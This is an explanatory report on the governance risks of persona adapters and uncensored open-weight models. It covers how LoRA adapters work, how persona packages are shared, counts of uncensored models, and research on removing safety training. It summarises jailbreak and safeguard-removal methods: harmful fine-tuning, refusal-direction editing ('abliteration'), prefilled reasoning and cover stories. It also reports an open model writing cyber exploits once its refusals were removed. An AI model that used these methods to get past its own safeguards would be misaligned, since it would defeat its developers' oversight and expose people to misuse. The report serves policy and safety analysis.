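# Governance Risks of Shared Persona Adapters for Open Language Models

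## What is a persona adapter, and what is shared with it?

A persona adapter is a small file of extra parameters that gives a language model a particular character, manner or set of values. People train these files for role-play, fiction, companionship and research, and publish them on model hubs, which are sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai for sharing models and adapters. An adapter works only when loaded with the much larger model it was trained for. Some adapters also change which requests the model refuses.

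The people who train, host and run an adapter may be strangers, and if the adapter contributes to harm, it may be hard to tell who is responsible. One proposed remedy is documentation. A provenance record identifies the adapter's maker, base model, training data and training method, and an evaluation record lists the tests run on the adapter, the configuration used and the results. How much these records could help depends first on what an adapter is and what is shared with it.

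### Models, fine-tuning and safety training

A language model generates text one small piece (a token) at a time, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of numbers, most of them arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices. Developers first set these numbers by pre-training the model to predict an enormous body of text. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) point out in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that only a small number of organisations have the computing clusters and data for this. Everyone else starts from an existing model. An adapter's base model is the model it modifies, and the adapter does nothing without it. Researchers sometimes use "base model" only for a model that has had no training beyond pre-training, but in adapter software a base model may already have had a good deal of further training.

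Fine-tuning is that further training, a shorter run on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which takes a lot of graphics memory. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of about 16 GB per billion parameters, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 128 GB, far more than an ordinary computer has. Adapter methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of new ones. This lets an individual fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

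Safety training is the part of a developer's fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. The developer typically trains the model on examples of good responses to such requests, or rewards the responses that human or automated raters prefer. The effects are stored in the same parameters as the model's other abilities, so later fine-tuning can disturb them. Researchers often measure the damage by the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. The community calls a model "uncensored" when somebody has deliberately removed or reduced its refusals.

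This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The company that runs a hosted model can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot technically control that copy, and the user can attach any adapter to it.

### How LoRA stores a change

The commonest way to train an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a hypothesis: the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple enough to write down with far fewer numbers than the matrix itself contains. Their method freezes the original matrix and trains only the change, as the product of two thin matrices:

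W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is a weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. Whoever trains the adapter chooses the number r, called the rank, and the constant α. A higher rank allows a more complicated change but makes the file larger, while α sets the strength of the change. W′ is the matrix the adapted model effectively uses. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like its base model at the first step.

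A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a size that occurs in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, gives the file size of an adapter for a whole model. A rank-16 adapter on every projection matrix of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 MB at two bytes each. The base model needs about 3.4 GB at the same precision. Adapters for a pirate persona and a medical assistant would be the same size if they were trained at the same rank on the same matrices, because the training data doesn't affect the number of parameters.

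A record of which adapter somebody ran needs to include the configuration file as well as the weights, because the factor α/r depends on settings in that file. The software reads α from this short file, which is stored beside the weights, so a user who doubles α doubles the adapter's effect without changing the weights file. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation also describes a variant that divides α by the square root of r, which at rank 16 multiplies the effect of the same matrices by four.

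### Three ways to produce a persona

There are two alternatives to a trained adapter. One is to describe the character in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The other is activation steering, which changes the intermediate numbers (activations) the model computes as it processes text. A recipient can inspect quite different things depending on the technique.

| Method | What the maker stores | What the maker shares | What a recipient can read before use |
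|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Words | A character card or system prompt | All the wording, given a suitable viewer |
| Activation steering | A vector, with a layer and a strength | The vector, or the prompts behind it | The layer, the strength and any prompts; the vector is a list of numbers |
| Trained adapter | Thin matrices for many layers, with a configuration file | The adapter's folder | The configuration and any description; the matrices are numbers |

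Prompting needs no training and changes no parameters. But according to *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), prompted models drift out of character over long conversations, and detailed instructions use up space in the context window, the limited text a model can process at once.

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) writes the operation as h′ = h + λv, where h is the activation at a given token, v the steering vector and λ the strength. To obtain v, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five prompts that evoke a behaviour and five that evoke its opposite or something neutral. They ran each prompt with 20 questions through Llama 3.1 8B and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15. The resulting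 vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up about 8 kilobytes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using the same kind of vector to predict how strongly a trait will appear in a reply, based on how closely the vector matches the activations at the end of the prompt.

Bas and Novak tested steering on 50 behaviours, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8, slightly higher than the 87.9 from prompting the same model. It scored far lower than prompting for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and lower for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). They explain that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply biography or vocabulary. Steering also made the answers less coherent, with an average coherence score of 49.3, against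 about 88 with prompting.

A trained adapter changes how the model behaves in every conversation without taking up space in the prompt. Developers can use such training to shape an assistant's general character, as in *Open Character Training* (2025), or to imitate one fictional person. An adapter may not convey a character better than a prompt does, though. In *PHASE-Tree*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same evolving character descriptions as prompt text and as LoRA weights. The text kept the model closer to the character's current state, while the adapter saved tokens. A second network produced the adapters by converting each description directly into weights, and *PHASE-Tree* attributes part of the shortfall to information lost in that compression. An adapter trained at length on a character's dialogue might do better.

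### What a persona package contains

An adapter alone rarely produces a finished persona. A persona package is whatever its makers share to produce the character: an adapter, a character card, a system prompt, settings, or a combination of these.

A character card is a text file that describes a character and supplies part of the model's prompt. SillyTavern, a chat interface for role-play, connects to both commercial services and models on the user's own machine, so the same card can work with either. According to SillyTavern's *Character Design* guide, the program sends the character's name, description, personality and scenario with every request. It sends the first message once, at the start, and keeps the sample dialogue until the chat history leaves no room for it.

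According to motioneffector's *File Formats*, a card is usually a PNG portrait with the character data encoded in the image's metadata, but it can also be a plain JSON text file or a zip bundle with the extension CHARX. An ordinary image viewer shows only the portrait. PNG cards are convenient but a little fragile, because some programs strip the hidden data when they save the image, as SillyTavern's *FAQ* warns users whose cards will not import.

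A card can hold more than a description. According to christophera's *Character Cards as Community Evolved Persona Specification*, the format's third version has room for a "lorebook", a set of passages that enter the prompt only when certain keywords come up in conversation. There are also fields for the creator's name and the card's version, but these are free text. A more consequential rule in the version 2 specification, reproduced in Docs.rs' *chara_card 0.3.1*, is that a card's own system prompt must by default replace the user's global one. A user who imports a card can therefore lose ground rules they wrote for every character, unless the card's author inserted a placeholder that restores them. Some programs give a card's developer further control. Luker's *Character Card Developer Guide* lists functions for reading the chat history, editing or deleting messages, and rewriting the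 card's own fields, including the system prompt.

Persona formats for AI agents, which act through software tools as well as chat, also include permissions. The ClawSouls specification has entries for author, version, licence, compatible models and allowed tools. Its sample persona, an infrastructure engineer, lists a web browser and command execution among its allowed tools. The package contains no model parameters, but it directly affects what a model can do on a user's computer.

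PEFT, Hugging Face's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, saves an adapter as three files. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists them as the weights, the configuration, and a README that serves as a model card, the hub's name for a descriptive page. The software can load the adapter without the README. The configuration does not have to name the base model, though Hugging Face recommends it. For a LoRA adapter, the configuration only has to give the adapter type and the list of matrices the adapter modifies.

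When the adapter's configuration file names the base model, loading is nearly automatic. The library finds the file and reads the name, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide explains, and can then load the base model and attach the adapter. A chat interface connects to the running model and, for each reply, combines the system prompt, the card and the recent conversation into one text. Sampling settings control how random the word choice is. Each of these pieces can come from a different author, and a user can swap any of them between messages.

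### Merging and quantisation

Merging is a routine operation that leaves an adapter no longer recognisable as one. In its simplest form, it carries out the addition in the LoRA formula once and saves the result, so the new file holds W′ where the base model held W, and B and A no longer exist separately. Hu and colleagues provided for this because a merged model runs as fast as the original. Merging the 35 MB adapter from *Heirloom* would produce a model of about 3.4 GB, with matrices of the same shapes as its base model's. Hugging Face cautions that users cannot unmerge the weights or switch the adapter off afterwards. Someone who kept the adapter can still subtract BA to recover the base model, and someone who has the exact base model can subtract that to isolate the change, but someone with only the merged file can do neither. "Merging" can also mean combining several models into one set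 of parameters, for instance by averaging them, which makes any single adapter's contribution even harder to isolate.

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the conversion program typically divides the weights into small groups, records a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest available level. This shrinks an eight-billion-parameter model from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB, but the rounding cannot be reversed. If the levels lie at 0.10 and 0.12, and a merged adapter has moved a weight from 0.112 to 0.118, both values round to 0.12 and the change is lost. An equal move from 0.107 to 0.113 becomes a change from 0.10 to 0.12. Subtracting the base model from a merged and quantised file therefore gives a mixture of the adapter's change and rounding error.

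Many users download models in this converted form, often from a redistributor, an account that converts and republishes models that other people modified. The download looks like any other model file. The names of the adapter, its maker and its base model stay attached only if the redistributor or the conversion program copies them.

### Why size and portability matter for governance

A 35 MB file costs almost nothing to store or send, and anyone can pass it on through a chat group or on a memory stick without a model hub. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, whose parameters take up 350 GB, need about 354 GB of storage if they share one base model and 35 TB if each is a full copy.

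Every user of an adapter must still get the base model from somewhere, which in principle gives the base model's developer and hosts some influence. This dependence also complicates testing, because an adapter is made for a particular version of a model and the software does not always enforce the match. Chen and colleagues moved personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same architecture. The adapters loaded unchanged, but average accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the new combination got wrong 23% of the answers that the old one had got right. The task was tagging films, so those figures can't be assumed to hold for personas. They do show that an adapter can load without an error and still behave differently, so a test result applies only to the adapter and the base model version that were tested together. PEFT's configuration file has a field for that version,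 but it is empty in Hugging Face's own example.

An adapter is harder to inspect than a character card, in which a reader can see an instruction to be cruel or to ignore the user's age. An adapter file contains labels such as "layer.0.attention.self.query", which show where the change applies, followed by millions of decimals from which a reader cannot tell what the change does. Hugging Face's default file format, safetensors, avoids a known weakness of an older format, whose files could run hidden code when loaded, but a file that is safe to open can still make a model behave badly. To learn how an adapter behaves, a recipient has to run it with its base model or trust the maker's description in the README, which the software does not require.

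## Who makes and trades persona adapters and uncensored models?

No one appears to have published a count of persona adapters. Researchers have counted characters written as text and uncensored models, most of which people share as complete models rather than adapters. Hobbyists often run these characters on uncensored models, so the counts are the best available guide to who supplies personas and why, but they cannot substitute for a count of adapters.

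### From maker to user

A modified model often passes through several accounts before anyone chats with it. A maker fine-tunes or edits an open-weight model and uploads the result, usually to Hugging Face. A redistributor then quantises it, commonly into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Some copies then go to a registry such as the one for Ollama, a program that downloads a model and runs it locally with a single command. Application developers build chatbots and other tools on these copies, and some charge for access.

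Many makers want the model for their own fiction, role-play or work that ordinary models refuse to help with. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models and the services built on them, found 1,390 models intended for professional tasks such as coding, medical advice and offensive cybersecurity. Makers can also gain a reputation and, occasionally, a paid commission by publishing a model. Some makers ask for donations, but there are no good figures on what they earn.

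Redistributors gain a following by making other people's models easier to run, and hubs gain visitors by hosting them. According to Lin and colleagues, smaller hubs copy models from Hugging Face to make their own catalogues more attractive. A third of the uncensored models in their study were also on at least one of five other hubs.

Users get a model that refuses less and that they can run in private. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that this privacy makes it hard to know what people do with such models. The supply is much easier to see, since WYSU also noted that the models and the tools for making them are on Hugging Face and GitHub, the main site for sharing software. After attending a demonstration of uncensored models in April 2026, however, a member of the US House of Representatives described the software as available on "kind of the black market".

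### The 10a Labs study

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, contains the most recent count. It covers models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched the site for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and went through everything published by 15 prolific makers. This gave them 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is the folder and page through which an account publishes a model). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates by type and rejected 30% as false positives.

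Of the 12,360 remaining repositories, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies of such models, 547 were merges, and 178 were malicious datasets. Some makers produce their originals with LoRA, but 10a Labs gives no separate figure for adapters, so the model figures are best read as counts of whole models.

The study found at least 1,055 makers of uncensored models and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the makers also redistributed. Most makers (61%) published a single uncensored model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, and three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. The largest published 2,905 and takes public requests on a page with about 3,000 discussions. The third largest converts models of every kind, and uncensored ones are a small part of its output. Because the copies are in separate accounts, they can stay online when an original disappears.

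Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies a lot. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. Without that maker, the overall average falls to about 1.9.

Production sped up in November 2025, after a developer released a tool that automates the removal of refusals. Makers had published about 89 original models a month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055 in that later period. Among people who used the tool, 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning methods.

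The tool may not explain the whole rise, since it accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout, makers using other methods published around 155 a month, well above the earlier rate. Some of these makers may have used the tool without saying so, since 21% of all originals come with no information about the technique.

Nobody checked the study's GPT-5 classifications against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The totals count repositories, and two repositories can contain the same weights, so 3,471 is not the number of distinct models. The keyword search also misses models whose names and descriptions don't reveal what they are, and the researchers did not search private repositories or other hubs such as China's ModelScope.

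### Why the totals differ

In two earlier studies, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, and Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models. All three studies cover Hugging Face and must have counted many of the same repositories, so their totals cannot be added.

| Study | Latest data | What the total includes | Total | Copies within the total |
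|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Models matching keywords such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | 8,608 | No separate count; more than half use GGUF |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Deliberately uncensored models and models that never had safety training | 11,598 | 8,647 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Deliberately uncensored models, merges and malicious datasets | 12,360 | 8,164 |

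Compressed copies make up much of every total. Without them, Lin and colleagues would have counted about 2,950 models, and 10a Labs would have counted about 4,000 originals and merges. The dates also matter because only the 10a Labs data extend past the release of the automated tool.

The studies also define "uncensored" differently. The most popular model in Lin and colleagues' list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads. The French company Mistral AI released it without safeguards, so it doesn't meet the narrower definition, which covers only deliberately modified models. The choice of definition has a large effect on estimates of demand. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, and nearly half of those come from ten models, several of them general-purpose models that never had safety training. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million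 downloads for all the repositories with available data, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, since one person may download the same model many times.

Lin and colleagues had a better way of finding uncensored models that are not labelled as such. They started with 1,218 models labelled as uncensored, an equal number labelled as safety-trained, and a smaller set of labelled datasets. They linked 17,104 models to the models and data their makers had built them from, and trained a neural network to infer the missing labels from those links. The network could identify a model with an uninformative description if its maker had trained it on a dataset of harmful answers. The researchers tested 84 of the models that the network had labelled uncensored and judged that all 84 were uncensored. On average,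 these models answered 69% of harmful prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for the safety-trained models in the test.

Sokhansanj's search is more likely to include models that nobody has uncensored, because "roleplay" was one of the keywords and a maker can train a model for role-play without deliberately changing its refusals. He tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. But he chose the 20 by family, favouring large and recent models, so we cannot infer from this result how many of the 8,608 would comply.

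In both keyword studies, a few accounts did most of the distribution. In Sokhansanj's data, the five most downloaded accounts received 60.6% of all recorded downloads. Most of the leading accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams, and Hugging Face does not require them to give real names.

### Applications and paid services

10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. Only 92 applications were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Developers favoured models that were easy to install. In their documentation, 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications used a single family of uncensored models that is available by default in Ollama's registry. The number of new applications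 began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared, so easier installation probably contributed more to this growth than the later increase in new models.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category includes tools designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much legal adult material. The study labels the other 75% ambiguous and has no category for harmless applications. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub projects by hand. The reviewers classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling, and thought most of the others had benign purposes. The gap between 25% and 6% is partly due to different searches and dates, but the definition of "malicious" also makes a large difference.

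Role-play is far more prominent among web services. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 of 188 websites advertising uncensored text generation used uncensored open-weight models. Of these 52 services, 37 offered sexual role-play. About 37% of the 52 charged a subscription, 35% sold credits and the rest were free. The subscription service Muah.AI had more than 14,000 active users on its Discord server and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. Users of at least 183 Discord accounts said they had paid. The service had also renamed two openly available uncensored models, so its customers could not easily tell which models they were using or who had made them.

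Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 text, image, video and audio models, paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to make an uncensored version of Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-24B. According to 10a Labs, community redistributors then published 73 copies of it, some through the same accounts that convert hobbyists' work. Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models and $0.50 for a role-play version. The company commissioned a whole model, and there is no comparable documented case of a company paying for a persona adapter.

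### The trade in written characters

Far more people write characters than modify models. On Character.AI, a commercial site with over 20 million monthly users, creators only have to supply a name and an opening message. The company's own language model generates the character's replies, so creators never handle model weights. New characters are public by default.

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) examined 2.1 million English greetings by about a million users to see which fictional worlds people draw on, which character types recur across them, and how power and gender interact in the opening scenes. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) covered 5.76 million characters from 337,863 creators, or about 17 per creator, compared with about two in Lee and Joseph's data. Kieserman and colleagues'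 sample probably contains an unusual number of prolific creators, because they started with creators whose characters appeared in a list curated by the site and then collected those creators' other public characters.

Their close reading of 2,468 characters gives a better idea of what creators want. Many characters were for romantic role-play, typically with the character as a dominant young man and the user in a weaker position, such as his assistant. Others set up a scene or a fantasy world for the user to explore. Some characters were used far more than others. The median character in the full collection had exchanged 733 messages with users, compared with almost 29 million for the median in a sample of the 1,468 most popular.

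Chub AI works differently, because users can download its characters as cards and run them elsewhere. 404 Media's *DIY Chatbots Unleash Large Language Models’ Repressed Sexuality* described the site when GPT-4 and Google's Bard were current. The site then offered thousands of free characters, many of them sexual and some extreme. Makers told the reporter they made characters because they enjoyed the writing, wanted to see whether an idea would work, or needed to get something off their chests. One used cards of his own characters to prepare for role-play with other people.

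At first, many users ran these cards on commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which prohibited sexual content and banned repeat offenders. OpenAI also sent a cease-and-desist letter to Janitor.ai, another character site, and its administrators then had to host their own model. People who run models locally have no account for a company to ban, and users told 404 Media that local models appealed to them because nobody else could read their conversations.

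### Running a character on a local model

A hobbyist who moves a character to a home computer usually starts by choosing a model that fits in the computer's memory. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common size was about eight billion parameters. The hobbyist then downloads a quantised copy, loads it in a program such as Ollama, connects it to SillyTavern and imports the card. The card determines who the character is and how the scene begins, while the model's fine-tuning affects the style of the prose and how readily it continues a violent or sexual scene. The hobbyist can add an adapter for a particular voice or character, but many role-play models already have such changes merged in.

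The card writer may have tested the character on a different model, and the model maker can't know which cards people will load. If the character produces something harmful, an investigator may not be able to tell from the conversation alone whether the card or the fine-tuning caused it.

Written role-play can also become training data. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets containing harmful material that people had used, or could use, to train uncensored models. The makers of 28 of these datasets collected text from sites including Reddit, role-play forums, Chub AI and Character.AI. Someone who wrote a scene for a chatbot may therefore have helped train a model without knowing it.

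### How many persona adapters are there?

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* that Hugging Face hosts "hundreds of thousands" of LoRA adapters, which is the nearest available figure to a count. They based the estimate on the hub's listing for the PEFT library, which also supports image models, so it does not cover language-model adapters alone. The base model with the most adapters, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, had just over 1,000. The researchers kept 958 of these after dropping adapters that had no licence information, used unusual settings or had faulty files. In a few cases, the matrices did not fit the base model that the adapter named. They did not record how many of the 958 were personas.

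Other studies show that adapters are common but don't measure how common. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that people who modify newer generative models such as Llama 3 overwhelmingly use adapters. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) found that 98.4% of the 20,834 model cards that named a single adapter technique named LoRA. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributed 5% of Hugging Face downloads to models that had gone through parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a second round of modification. That figure covers models of every kind and isn't broken down by the purpose of the fine-tuning.

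Lin and colleagues found 358 uncensored models whose makers said they had used LoRA and 134 whose makers said they had used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantised base model. These are minimum figures, because only 562 of the 11,598 descriptions specified a training method. They may also include models that weren't published as adapters, because many makers merge the adapter into the base model first. The same study found 3,446 models advertised for sexual role-play, but these aren't necessarily personas, because a role-play model can play any character a user describes.

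The study does describe one clear LoRA persona, a GitHub application trained on Adolf Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered almost all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racist hatred, while two safety-trained models refused more than 90% of them. The researchers class its base model as uncensored too, so this comparison cannot show how much the persona training contributed.

A proper count would have to identify personas from names, tags and model cards, which are often missing or uninformative. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that a third had no model card. About 30% of the cards for modified models contained phrases showing that software had generated at least some of the text. An automatically generated card may list the base model and training settings but not the adapter's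 persona.

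## How does fine-tuning remove safety training?

A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities, and anyone who has those weights can change them. Some people remove refusals deliberately, by retraining the model on new examples or directly editing the weights that produce refusals. Others weaken refusals by accident while training a model for something harmless. Accidental loss matters most for well-meaning makers of persona adapters, because they have no particular reason to check for it.

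### Why refusals are easy to lose

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that its answers become more like the training examples. The ordinary procedure does not protect behaviour that the examples leave out. If a dataset consists of cheerful conversations with a pirate, the software scores the model only on how well it imitates the pirate, so training favours a change that improves the imitation even if it also weakens refusals.

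Fine-tuning can weaken other abilities in the same way, but refusals may be unusually fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several reasons that researchers have found. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" usually continues with help. Safety training can therefore produce a high refusal rate by making the apology likely, while changing little about what the model would write after a different opening. Further training only has to shift the odds on those few tokens to undo the refusals, and most collections of helpful answers make a helpful opening more likely.

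Refusals also seem to depend on a small share of the parameters, so a limited change can disable them. A third explanation is that developers use far less data for safety training than for pre-training, and further training tends to move the model back towards its earlier behaviour. These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that removing refusals should take little compute and leave most of the model's other abilities unchanged.

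### Deliberate retraining

The best-known early demonstration used a LoRA adapter. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned what was then Meta's largest open-weight chat model on one graphics processor for less than $200. They wrote a test of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking and weapons. The original model refused 618 (78.9%), and the model with the adapter refused three (0.4%). On a second, public set of 520 requests, the adapted model refused five.

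The researchers found that the training had not damaged the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. They counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. This method can miss an unusually worded refusal, but the drop from 618 refusals to three is too large for missed refusals to explain. The method also doesn't show whether an answer would be useful to a criminal. The researchers did not release the adapter.

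In the same year, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al.) found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to undo much of a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened it somewhat.

Later work has not found a model that withstands a determined attempt to remove its safety training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at best make harmful fine-tuning more laborious.

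A list of training data may not reveal that someone removed a model's safety training on purpose. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers encoded harmful requests and answers so that every training example looked innocent. The researchers wanted to get past companies that screen their customers' training data, but the same encoding could fool someone reading an adapter's provenance record.

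### Editing refusals out of the weights

Developers can also remove refusals without any training examples. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference was a vector much like the steering vectors used to produce a persona. Adding it to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. They could also make the removal permanent by changing the weight matrices so that their outputs had no component in that direction.

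Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, note that this editing led Qwen chat models to carry out up to about 80% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. They also cite later studies suggesting that refusal may involve several directions, and that a model's recognition that a request is harmful is partly separate from its tendency to refuse it. The technique still works despite these findings. Hobbyists call it "abliteration", and the tool released before the surge of new uncensored models in late 2025 automates it.

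### The GLM-5.3 study

The most detailed recent case concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, studied it for Anthropic, a competitor that doesn't release its own models' weights. They were interested in it because it can build working cyberattacks on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that it built a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of such abilities, succeeded in 56 of 410.

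GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. The researchers placed it in a simulated world and tried three ways around the refusal, with 50 trials of each variant. The figures below are from Vonk's account of the study.

| What the researchers changed | Share of trials in which GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|
| The prompt, by adding a false cover story | 64% |
| The start of the model's reasoning, written as if it had already agreed | 92% |
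| The weights, by removing refusals | 100% |

Fifty trials are too few to distinguish a true rate of 100% from one of about 95%, but all three methods clearly worked. The 92% result fits the idea that safety training mainly affects how a reply begins.

After the researchers edited GLM-5.3's weights, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. They estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is more than Lermen and colleagues spent in 2023, but GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware to run. Other people put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

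Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's safety training is harder to remove. Two of the three methods require writing the start of the model's reasoning or editing its weights, which Anthropic's customers cannot do because Anthropic hosts the model. Customers can try the third method, a cover story, but Claude refused it. Zhipu AI held back its model's weights for two weeks after the launch to finish safety testing and hardening, but this did not prevent people from removing the refusals afterwards.

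The study measured the model's behavior in a simulation, and there is much less evidence of actual harm. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out. Lambert considers this an argument against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is fairly weak evidence of safety, since attackers seldom disclose which model they used and a downloaded model sends no logs to its developer. The simulation study also tested a whole model with edited weights, so it isn't direct evidence about adapters.

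### Accidental loss during harmless fine-tuning

Results from experiments on harmless fine-tuning vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers chose the training examples. The most alarming figures come from examples selected because they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used this approach on three models that accept speech and other sound. Fine-tuning on the selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get around the models' safeguards from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This shows how severe an accidental loss of safety training can be, but few hobbyists would assemble such a dataset by chance, and audio models may behave differently from text models.

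Han and Takahashi tested models that people had already published on Hugging Face, which is closer to a persona maker's situation. Their main group was versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's one-billion-parameter model. They used 15 public benchmarks to compare each version with Meta's own chat version, which has had safety training. The scores below are point changes from Meta's chat version, and a negative number is always worse. "Safety" covers general harmful requests, and "cyber" covers requests for help with cyberattacks.

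| What the model was for | Safety | Cyber | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools (model A) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Calling software tools (model B) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| Coding | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| Cybersecurity | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Following general instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |
| Unclear | −14.2 | −29.9 | −12.5 |
| Refusing less (deliberately edited) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
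| Meta's version before chat and safety training | −17.5 | −34.5 | −13.5 |

The average safety loss across all eight models is 4.9 points, but this overstates the accidental loss. Meta's earlier version never had the safety training, and somebody deliberately edited another model to weaken its safety. The model with the unclear purpose scores very close to Meta's earlier version, which suggests that its maker started from that version rather than the chat model. The remaining five lost 1.1 points on average. Four became less safe, by between 1.1 and 5.7 points, and one became safer. All five lost more in knowledge and reasoning, about 9.7 points on average, which their makers presumably didn't want either.

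The deliberately edited model scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the original. Either the editing had little effect on this model, or the combined score is not very sensitive to missing refusals. If the score is insensitive, the small accidental safety losses may be larger than they look.

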